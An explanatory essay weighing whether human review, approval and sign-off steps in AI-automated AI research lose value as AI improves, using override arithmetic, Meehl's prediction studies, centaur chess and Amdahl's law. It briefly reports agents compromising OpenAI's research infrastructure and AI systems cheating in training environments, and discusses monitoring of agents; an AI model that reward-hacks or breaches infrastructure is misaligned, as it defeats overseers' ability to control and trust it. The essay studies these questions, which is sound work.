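# Whether human judgment steps in AI research become useless or harmful as AI improves

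## The human judgment steps that remain in automated AI research

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which AI agents propose, run and analyse most of the experiments. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task of many steps by itself. It writes code, starts a run, reads the output and picks the next thing to try. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now use such agents heavily in their own research. The human judgment steps that remain are the points where the work waits for a person to choose, assess or approve something.

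People disagree about whether human judgment steps will remain useful. The steps made sense while people knew more about the research than the AI systems did. But AI systems may come to judge research better than the people who check them, and then the checks would need another justification or should be dropped.

### One project from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a laboratory wants its next language model to learn more from the same amount of computing. The AI agents' job is to improve the training recipe, which includes the mix of texts, their order, the size of each learning step and dozens of other settings. They try 400 changes on small models, combine the best ones and test the combination on a larger model.

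The first human judgment step is choosing the research question. A laboratory could spend the same weeks making a model cheaper to run or making it refuse dangerous requests. The research lead decides using earlier results, the computing budget and perhaps a list of proposals from AI agents, without knowing how any of the proposals would turn out. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list this kind of choice among the tasks of research scientists, along with forming hypotheses, allocating computing resources and interpreting surprising results. They list writing code, monitoring runs and fixing bugs as engineers' tasks. AI seemed to them to help most with engineering at the time, especially coding.

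The next step that needs a person is approving large trials. The agents start small runs without asking because those use little compute, but a trial near full size might occupy a large share of the laboratory's chips for weeks. The person approving it receives a ranked table, some curves and the agents' written case that a gain on small models will carry over to a large one. She could open the log of any of the 400 runs, but she will probably open only a few. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so she has to decide whether an uncertain gain justifies the compute.

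When the agents report that the new recipe reaches the old score with 10% less computing, someone has to accept or reject that finding. The saving may be real. It may also come from a bug, from test questions that slipped into the training data, from less careful tuning of the old recipe, or from luck, since 400 attempts give many chances for a lucky result. If none of the 400 changes had any effect, and the agents kept every change that passed a statistical test with a 5% rate of false alarms, about 20 useless changes would survive. A second round on those 20, with fresh random starting points and the same threshold, would leave about one. A reviewer who knows this asks for the second round, but the code, the scores and the report all come from the agents, and she may have only an afternoon to review them. Toner and colleagues observed that researchers already struggle to understand the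 outputs of AI systems fully, and they expected further automation to bring fewer outputs that people can read and less time to review them.

The last step is the sign-off before the recipe goes into a model that the public will use or that will itself do research. The person who signs has the accepted result, the safety tests and the schedule. She decides both whether the recipe works and whether the company should use it now, with whatever doubts remain, when other people will bear part of the risk. She can refuse, and in some cases she can stop work already under way. Laboratories do use that power. After discovering on July 20, 2026, that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which its training ran and later restored it under much tighter restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

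When a person at any of these points reverses a conclusion or decision that an AI has reached, that is an override.

### Knowledge, preference and authority

A person who signs off on a step in automated AI research may be contributing knowledge, saying what they want, or simply exercising their authority to decide.

Knowledge matters for judging whether the result is right, including whether the 10% saving is real and will hold at full size. Nobody involved controls the answers, so whoever predicts them more reliably is the better judge, regardless of job title.

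Preference judgments depend on what the laboratory wants. Suppose the new recipe saves computing but yields a model that is slightly worse in Swahili. An agent could measure both effects precisely, but somebody would still have to decide whether the trade is a good one. An AI might learn to predict the research lead's decision, perhaps better than she can herself, so the argument that human judgment becomes useless as AI improves could partly apply to preference too. But the prediction is correct only if it matches what she wants.

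Approving a training run requires the authority to commit the company's money. A manager or a board has that authority, and others can question them afterwards and remove them. An outsider who is right about the training recipe still cannot approve the run.

If an AI never erred about how an experiment would turn out, accepting or rejecting the result would require almost no human judgment. To approve a costly run, a person would only have to decide whether the money has a better use. Choosing the question and giving final sign-off would still require a good deal of judgment, because they depend on aims and on who answers for the consequences.

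The argument against human steps is most directly about knowledge. Several of the replies rest on preference or authority, so they could hold even if every factual claim in the argument were correct. Someone who insists that people must stay in the loop may mean that people catch mistakes or that they have a right to decide, and a study of accuracy is evidence only about the first.

### Outcome-gradable problems and research taste

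How much knowledge a person can still add depends on the kind of problem. On an outcome-gradable problem, a program can score progress without human judgment. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Clark, describes a clear example. Anthropic gives its models a small program that trains a language model on an ordinary processor, and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the measured speedup, which averaged 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. Clark also says that work on kernels, the low-level code that fits operations such as matrix multiplication to a particular chip, suits AI unusually well because it has "easily verifiable rewards". When trials take few resources and the score is trustworthy, agents can test an idea without anyone judging it first.

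The recipe project only partly fits this description. Performance for a given amount of computing can be measured, but a person chose that measure, and it may be a poor stand-in for what the laboratory wants. A score can also reward the wrong thing. Clark notes that cheating is sometimes the best way for an AI to solve a task, even in carefully built training environments. The laboratory also can't get an automatic score for the large run until it has paid for that run.

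Those decisions require research taste, the skill of telling which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in. In the project, taste leads someone to suspect that the order of the texts matters, and to drop the idea in week two if it isn't working. According to gentic.news's summary of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own use of AI, people's remaining advantage for now is in choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic has begun to test this advantage by comparing its models' choices of next step with those of its researchers.

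Research taste, the ability to judge which projects are worth pursuing, is hard to evaluate because a laboratory seldom learns what the projects it rejected would have produced. A research lead can turn down good questions for years without anything in her records showing the mistake. For the same reason, it is hard to prove that an AI has better taste than she does.

It is also unclear how much taste the research needs. Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but that it may not have to. He thinks the field advances mostly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that transformative ideas come only occasionally. If that is right, agents with mediocre taste could do much of the work, though more slowly than agents with real insight.

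### How far automation had gone by autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published its first index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

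In the recipe project, AL4 would mean that the research lead types a paragraph and the agents carry out the search. She still makes the initial choice and the final judgment. The 26% figure describes how the work gets done, not whether her supervision improves any of it.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The company also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. This monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour, not whether research is sound, but it gives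 a sense of the scale at which people now supervise.

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calculated its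 success rates with an AI classifier, and only on tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, so the rates are least informative about judgment-heavy work.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. A partial outside check came on November 5, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Staff with access to the best internal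 model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than the acceleration in benchmark scores, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of progress.

The check has a large gap because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, as METR disclosed, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. He also summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

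Anthropic expects the human share to shrink. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said in a November 10 filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. It based this conclusion on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

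AI companies face pressure both to remove human steps and to add them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* says companies have "major incentives to take humans out of the loop" because automating first could bring a decisive advantage. Human code review is already the bottleneck for Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Yet when a newly trained model pushes the frontier forward, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it help build later models, so that people have time to study it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The model may do safety work immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require all developers of such models to wait 60 to 90 days. A critic in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the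 work it forbids and the safety work it exempts.

### The argument and the replies

The argument against keeping people at these points is that once AI systems judge research better than people do, a person with the power to override them will reverse more good decisions than bad ones, and will add bias and delay. The steps would then make nobody safer and would remain only for appearance.

There are three objections to the conclusion. The first, based on legitimacy and accountability, is that some decisions belong to people who must answer for them, however well a machine would decide. The second is that people should keep checkpoints where they can still halt or reverse the work, in case the AI is wrong in a way nobody has noticed. The third is that judgment may pass to AI systems, but people should hand it over in stages, as the evidence for each kind of decision comes in.

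## The argument that human review adds error and bias

A reviewer who judges research less well than an AI can still improve its decisions if she catches enough of its mistakes. So the argument against human review needs more than the claim that AI judgment is better. For any one human judgment step, it goes like this:

1. AI systems come to judge research more accurately than the people who review them. (Empirical.)
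2. Reviewers can't tell the AI's mistakes from its good calls well enough, so their overrides spoil more decisions than they repair. (Empirical.)
3. Reviewers also favour some kinds of ideas over others, so the damage falls on the same kinds of research again and again. (Empirical.)
4. The step has no other benefit large enough to make up for this. (Partly empirical. Whether the step prevents accidents is a question of fact, but how much accountability is worth is a question of values.)
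5. A step that makes decisions worse, with nothing to make up for it, should go. (A value judgment.)
6. So the step should go.

Delay is a separate complaint, and the argument from error works without it.

### What overrides do to accuracy

Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no calls, such as whether a finding is real, and gets a share *a* of them right. A person reviews every call. She reverses a share *u* of the right calls and a share *v* of the wrong ones. The calls that end up right are those the AI got right and she left alone, plus those the AI got wrong and she reversed:

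accuracy after review = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

Her review repairs (1 − a)v of the calls and spoils au of them. It helps only if she repairs more than she spoils, which means that

v/u > a/(1 − a)

The left side measures how well she picks out mistakes, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right. If she reverses 5% of the right calls and 40% of the wrong ones, she is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong call as a right one. Even then, whether she helps depends on how often the AI is right.

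| AI alone | AI after her review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84% |
| 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 92.25% |
| 99% | 94.45% |

A human reviewer who reverses 40% of an AI's wrong decisions and 5% of its correct ones helps when the AI is right 80% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, she corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 40. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she corrects 40 and introduces 45. She is as skilled as before, but there are fewer mistakes for her to correct and more correct decisions for her to reverse. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, her review would improve the results only if she were more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. If she still caught 40% of the mistakes, she would break even by reversing about four in every thousand correct decisions.

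By the same formula, better AI judgment is enough by itself to make review harmful if the reviewer ignores the AI's call, always substitutes her own, and is equally accurate on the calls it gets right and the calls it gets wrong. Review then helps only if she is more accurate than the AI. Most reviewers don't work this way. The reviewer in the table would raise an AI's accuracy from 85% to 86.75%, even if she would get only 70% right on her own, because she leaves most of its calls unchanged.

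The formula assumes that reversing a wrong call makes it right. This is true of yes-or-no calls but not of a choice among 400 changes to a training recipe, where the reviewer can reject the agents' bad choice and pick another bad one. It also assumes that *u* and *v* stay fixed as the AI improves. In practice, the remaining mistakes may be subtler, so the reviewer catches fewer of them, or she may learn to trust the AI and reverse fewer good calls.

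A human reviewer doesn't have to check every call an AI makes. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate overall but only 75% accurate on the tenth of its calls that it marks as uncertain, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors she sees but wrongly changes 5% of the correct calls. If she reviews only the uncertain calls, their accuracy rises to 81.25% and overall accuracy rises to about 95.6%. If she reviews every call, overall accuracy falls to 92.25%. This is an argument against reviewing everything. It is an argument against all review only if the AI is very accurate even where it is unsure, or can't tell where it is unsure.

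A laboratory could measure these rates. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) suggest planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch, which gives *v*. The laboratory would also need to plant sound results to measure *u*, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

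A laboratory usually shouldn't count every mistake equally, as accuracy does. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a better training recipe may delay the team by a few weeks, but one who lets a false result through may lead the company to waste a very large training run or release a faulty model to the public.

If missing an error in a batch of AI-accepted findings does ten times as much harm as blocking a good result, review reduces total harm when 10(1 − a)v is greater than au. For the same reviewer, the AI accuracy above which review does more harm than good rises from 88.9% to about 98.8%. Out of 2,000 findings accepted by an AI that is 95% accurate, 100 are false. The reviewer catches 40 of those and blocks 95 good ones, so accuracy falls. But if each blocked good result counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 400 units and causes 95.

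This is a strong reply to anyone who judges human review by accuracy alone, but it doesn't remove the turning point. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the turning point moves to about 99.9%, which an AI could in principle pass too.

The reply also supports only the power to block findings. Suppose the same reviewer can rescue findings that the AI has rejected. Each correct rejection she overturns lets in an error that does ten units of harm, and each wrong one she overturns recovers a result worth one unit of benefit. Her review then does more good than harm only if fewer than about 44% of the AI's rejections are correct. So a laboratory that fears false results might sensibly let her veto findings the AI accepts but not revive those it rejects.

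In small early trials, wrongly blocking an idea may do more harm than wrongly approving one. A failed run wastes a little computing, while a reviewer who blocks an unusual idea may lose something valuable. If losing the idea is ten times as bad as wasting the run, her veto does more harm than good once more than about 44% of the agents' proposals are worth trying.

### Formulas against experts

Researchers compared expert judgment with mechanical rules long before AI systems could do research. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. He scored each offender by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and sentence, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and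 they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well in every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The experts' training and experience made little or no difference to the results.

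In most of these studies, the expert had all the information the rule used, and more. In Sarbin's 1943 study of first-year college grades, for example, the equation used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form, an earlier interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student. They predicted grades as well as the equation did for female students and less well for male students.

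That is good evidence that extra information often does not make an expert more accurate than a simple rule. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because the comparison was between an expert's prediction and a rule's. An expert who saw the rule's answer and changed it only occasionally might have been more accurate than either.

Grove and Meehl rejected the suggestion that experts and rules complement each other and so needn't compete. They called it a plausible-sounding compromise that avoids the practical question of how to turn a given set of facts into one prediction. If an AI concludes that a 10% saving is real and the reviewer concludes that it comes from a bug, the laboratory can't act on both.

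But they also said that the dispute was about practical predictions, such as how a patient or an offender will turn out, not about how scientists do research. They thought researchers get ideas from both statistics and experience. Predicting whether a saving will hold at full size is fairly close to what they studied, but choosing what to investigate is much further from it, so anyone who extends the argument to research taste needs other evidence.

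Meehl allowed an exception, which psychologists call the broken leg case. Suppose a rule gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the rule, because it doesn't account for broken legs and someone who has just broken his leg almost certainly won't go.

A reviewer who overrides the AI only on the basis of facts like that will miss most of its mistakes but reverse almost none of its correct calls. If she reverses 5% of the wrong calls and 0.1% of the right ones, she improves the results of any AI that is less than 98% accurate. With an AI that is 95% accurate, she is more useful than the reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes, because that reviewer also reverses so many correct calls.

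In a laboratory, a "broken leg" (a fact that justifies overriding a formula's prediction) might be a chip fault that a colleague mentioned at lunch and nobody wrote down. But people also see such exceptions where there are none. In most of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had extra facts that could have revealed exceptions, yet they rarely outperformed the formulas. Real exceptions may also become rarer as laboratories give agents access to more of their internal records.

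The rule doesn't have to be very good. Statisticians normally choose the weight of each input to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that rules with cruder weights still beat expert intuition, provided that the inputs and the outcome are all numbers. The weights could be equal, or they could be fitted to an expert's own past predictions. A rule fitted to those predictions contains only what the expert put into it, so its advantage must come from treating every case the same way.

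### How bias enters

Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. If two research leads rank the same 20 proposals differently, the laboratory's research depends partly on which of them does the ranking. Inconsistency alone doesn't push decisions in any particular direction, so some of its effects cancel out over many decisions.

A reviewer's biases don't cancel out over many proposals, because they count against every proposal of the kind she dislikes. If she has worked on one technique for ten years, she can easily imagine how it might succeed, and an unfamiliar technique looks riskier to her than it is. She may also favour an elegant method she can explain on one page over an ugly one that scores better. The laboratory seldom tries the proposals she rejects, so she has little chance to learn that she was wrong.

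*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a well-known essay by a senior AI researcher, argues that AI researchers have had this bias. It reviews 70 years of work and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the long run. Many computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. When a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, these researchers "were not good losers", Sutton writes, and complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. He finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

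According to Sutton's account, the bias lasts because building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and researchers find it satisfying. He says that it later stops helping and can even hold back progress. A reviewer who approves a hand-designed change because it makes sense and improves a small model could easily repeat the mistake, since the early results would seem to support her decision.

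But Sutton's history doesn't show that people should stop judging research, because people also chose the search and learning methods that won. In each of his examples, some researchers had better taste than others, and no AI was there to overrule any of them. His essay is a good reason to distrust the preference for building human knowledge into AI systems. A reviewer who has read it could try to correct for that preference, though Sutton says the field keeps making the same kind of mistake.

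Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is also an awkward source for anyone who wants to hand judgment to language models. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, reports that Sutton thinks language models are themselves on the wrong path because they learn by imitating people. Trask disagrees, arguing that relearning everything people and evolution have already worked out would take an enormous amount of computing. If Trask is right, inherited human knowledge is very valuable. Either way, a model that learned from researchers' writing may well favor the same fashionable ideas they do. The argument against human review holds only if the AI is less biased than the reviewer, or biased in less harmful ways, and its accuracy on tasks with clear answers doesn't settle that.

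Some biases concern the AI rather than the research. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, gives three reasons why people override reliable systems too often. They feel they should contribute something, especially when they are responsible for the outcome. They underestimate the system even after seeing figures on its accuracy. And they give less weight to advice from an AI than to the same advice from a person. All three raise *u*, the share of good calls that a reviewer reverses.

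Even so, the In-Mind article argues against removing people, because that would hold performance at the AI's own level and rule out synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. The article favors a system that decides by itself when it is confident and passes a case to a person when it is unsure or when that person is known to be good at such cases.

### Human and computer chess teams

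Chess is the usual example of people becoming useless beside a machine. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, a format in which each player works with a computer. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). He hoped for "the highest level of chess ever played", he wrote in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*.

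In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. The prize money attracted several groups of strong grandmasters, each using several computers, according to an excerpt from Garry Kasparov's essay in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Two American amateurs with three computers won. In another excerpt, in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov says the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions overcame the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' greater computing power.

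In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) says instead that the winning team played whatever move the computer recommended, without any human analysis. If so, the tournament is evidence against overrides, because the amateurs won without adding anything, not by managing their computers well as Kasparov describes. Kasparov's account is the better one to rely on, because Nielsen names no source and Kasparov at least explains what the amateurs were doing with three machines.

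Nielsen puts the best chess programs at an Elo rating of about 3,550 and the best people at about 2,850. Under the Elo formula, a player that far behind should score less than 2% of the available points. He also reports a 2024 analysis, which he doesn't identify, in which a grandmaster's departures from the computer's moves lowered the win rate by about 1 percent.

In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat a world-champion program. *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that people now added "absolutely nothing" to teams of people and chess programs. AlphaZero's victory was only indirect evidence for that, because its opponent was a program playing without human help.

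According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), in most cases the human partner chose which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment of his own. That stopped being worthwhile once the programs became strong enough. When a new variety of programs made the choice matter again, another program made it instead.

This is a reason to doubt that people will keep a lasting role in deciding which AI to trust. If one of a laboratory's AIs accepts a finding and another rejects it, a person could decide which is right today, but a program might learn to do it better.

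However, it is unusually easy in chess to test whether a human contribution helps. Every game has a result, everyone agrees that the aim is to win, and programs can play enormous numbers of games. A laboratory can't replay a year of research with and without its research lead, so her advantage could disappear as completely as the grandmaster's did without anyone noticing, or people could declare it gone too early.

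### What Nielsen leaves to people

Nielsen's essay applies the argument to all kinds of work. He wants keeping a human in the loop to die out or shrink drastically. He distinguishes agency, which is deciding to start a task, from judgment, which is choosing the methods and assessing the quality along the way. He argues that judgment is rapidly losing its value as AI improves, while agency remains "for now, paramount". In his example, he would decide which video to make and the AI would decide how to make it. He expects taste to lose importance too.

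On this view, AI first overtakes the average competent person, who then does harm by interfering, while a few exceptional people can still help. Nielsen's example is Steven Spielberg. A leading AI laboratory might reply that its research leads are just as exceptional in their field. That may be true of some of them, but Nielsen also thinks that people tend to overrate their own skill, so a research lead's confidence that she still helps is weak evidence that she does.

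Nielsen compares adding a weaker partner to averaging, which drags the result down towards the weaker one's level. The comparison doesn't fit a reviewer who steps in only when she has a good reason, and who can improve the decisions of an AI that is better than she is. Nielsen accepts elsewhere that people help when they supply something the AI lacks. He also wants designers to fix in advance the conditions under which an AI must hand control to a person, so that nobody has to rely on a reviewer's judgment in the moment.

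Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people working with a more accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues similarly conclude that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes results worse, but they warn that most of those experiments came before today's language models and often used simple classifiers.

They also leave people a larger role than Nielsen does. They want people to keep both the ability to know what to want and the ability to check what they get, and to practise the second deliberately so that it doesn't fade. Nielsen keeps mainly the first, concluding that people should decide which aims are worth pursuing and protect the values behind them. He expects some people to stay in the loop for accountability or other people's comfort, but not because they improve the decisions.

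In the recipe project, Nielsen's division would leave the research lead to decide whether cheaper training is worth pursuing, while the AI would choose the experiments and decide whether the 10% saving is real. These roles are harder to separate than he suggests, because what is worth pursuing depends partly on what is likely to work. If an AI forecasts that better than she does, the argument against her reviewing the results also applies to her choosing the question. She would still decide what the laboratory wants, but she would consult the AI's forecasts and need a good reason to depart from them.

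## The argument that human steps cost too much time

The argument that human steps take too much time doesn't depend on AI judgment being better than a human reviewer's, because even a reviewer who never makes a mistake takes time to read. The argument gets stronger as the rest of the research process gets faster.

Suppose one cycle of research, from an idea to an accepted result, takes 100 hours, and people account for 10 of them. The other 90 are spent writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI makes that work 30 times faster, those 90 hours become 3. The human part still takes 10, so the cycle takes 13 hours. Research is then 7.7 times faster rather than 30, and people account for 77% of the time.

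Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

overall gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Speed of everything except people | Length of cycle | Overall gain | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 100 hours | 1 times | 10% |
| 2 times | 55 hours | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times | 53% |
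| 30 times | 13 hours | 7.7 times | 77% |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times | 92% |

However fast the machines become, the whole cycle speeds up by less than 10 times. In the 13-hour cycle, doubling the machines' speed again would save an hour and a half, while halving the human time would save five hours. Before the speed-up, saving those five hours would have shortened the cycle by only 5%.

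The 10 hours include waiting as well as reading. If the agents finish at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer opens their report at 9 a.m. on Monday, the work is on hold for 63 hours, even though reading the report may take only 20 minutes.

The agents can work on other projects while they wait, but then the laboratory needs more reviewers. One reviewer could keep up with nine projects running at once in the old cycle, but in the new one the laboratory would need more than three people reviewing at all times to keep up with one continuous stream of machine work. Extra reviewers don't help when the next experiment depends on the pending decision.

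### Karpathy's overnight run

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described taking himself out of such a cycle. He had hand-tuned the code that trains a small language model, using two decades of experience, and thought it was in good shape. Then he let an agent work on it overnight. According to a transcript of the No Priors podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, the agent found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay to one part of the model. Weight decay keeps a model's internal numbers from growing too large. He also hadn't tuned the optimizer, which adjusts those numbers, well enough. Searching by hand is slow because changing one setting shifts the best value of others.

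*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they cut the training time of a larger, though still fairly small, model by about 11%. Testing these changes on a second model makes luck a less likely explanation.

In Karpathy's published version of the system, each experiment trains the model for five minutes. If he had spent five minutes reviewing each result before letting the agent continue, and the agent had run only while he was at his desk, 700 experiments would have taken almost three working weeks.

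He concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", and he thinks researchers at the leading companies should do the same. He thinks they trust their intuition too much. They could still add ideas to a queue, but agents would try them out.

Karpathy limits this advice to work with objective metrics. He told No Priors that an agent can't do research this way unless the results can be evaluated automatically. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* also reports that he doubts progress on easily measured tasks will carry over smoothly to others. In the interview, he said models still do some things badly, such as working out what he meant and asking questions at the right time. He warned that pushing automation too far ahead of what works produces something that isn't useful.

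Karpathy chose the metric and wrote the agent's instructions. In the larger system he imagines, people might still sometimes check successful changes before adding them to the main code. Some critics said he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better models and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't read papers or learn from earlier experiments as his agent does. Whether or not his method is new, his case is good evidence against making a person approve every small trial on an outcome-gradable problem. His advice would change little in the recipe project, where the agents already start small runs without asking. His case doesn't support removing the person who chooses the question or signs off on the result.

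### Falling behind

One objection to accepting slower research for the sake of care is that safety research could fall behind capability research. Suppose the teams that make models more capable drop their human steps and finish a cycle in 3 hours, while the teams that make models safe keep theirs and need 13. If the two groups used to work at the same pace, the capability teams now finish more than four cycles for every one that the safety teams finish, and the safety teams are studying models that the laboratory has already replaced.

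This is a serious problem, but the laboratory can also solve it by making capability research wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new models works this way, since it exempts safety work. Dropping the human steps from safety research is riskier because much of that research lacks the objective metrics that Karpathy's advice requires. A program can time a training run more directly than it can score whether a model would behave well if it believed nobody was watching. Proposals to hand such work to AI systems, including those of the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Joe Carlsmith, have to deal with that difficulty.

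Competition gives AI labs another reason to hurry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow down, although no lab can risk slowing down alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down.

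A developer might worry that keeping human steps would let a rival catch up. At 100 hours per cycle, three months of research is about 22 cycles. If a rival is 22 cycles behind but needs only 3 hours per cycle, while the leader keeps its human steps and needs 13, the rival catches up in under four days.

Nothing like that has happened. METR's study of Anthropic found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests a more realistic case. If a cycle that used to take 100 hours now takes 50, and people still account for 10 of those hours, removing people would cut the cycle to 40. The rival would then need about six months to make up the same 22 cycles. Keeping people involved would still be a real disadvantage. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called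 a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial".

The competitive argument works better as a prediction of what companies will do than as a justification for doing it. If all companies drop their human steps, none gains much of an advantage over the others, and all of them lose whatever benefits the steps provided.

### Computing power may set the pace

Human time matters this much only if everything else can speed up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered such a speedup. Each employee would have 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much thinking. Its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

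The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Most said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said a shortage of computing power was already delaying experiments.

Suppose 60 of the 90 machine hours in the cycle are experiments that can't run any faster, while the other 30, spent on coding and analysis, shrink to one. The cycle now takes 71 hours, and the human steps take 10 of those, or 14%. Removing them would cut the cycle to 61 hours.

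If there is always a queue for the chips, the real loss is even smaller. The review delays one project, but other experiments use the chips in the meantime, so the laboratory runs just as many experiments as it would have without the review.

The interviewees expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because coding takes up most of the time in a small experiment. A human step therefore adds proportionally more delay between small trials than before a large run. A two-day review before a six-week training run adds only about 5% to the time.

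But bad choices also do more harm when computing power is scarce. One of the five researchers thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, though another thought it would hardly matter. If an AI chooses experiments better than the research lead does, her choices waste scarce computing power. So anyone who defends her role on the ground that computing power limits the speed of research also strengthens the argument from error.

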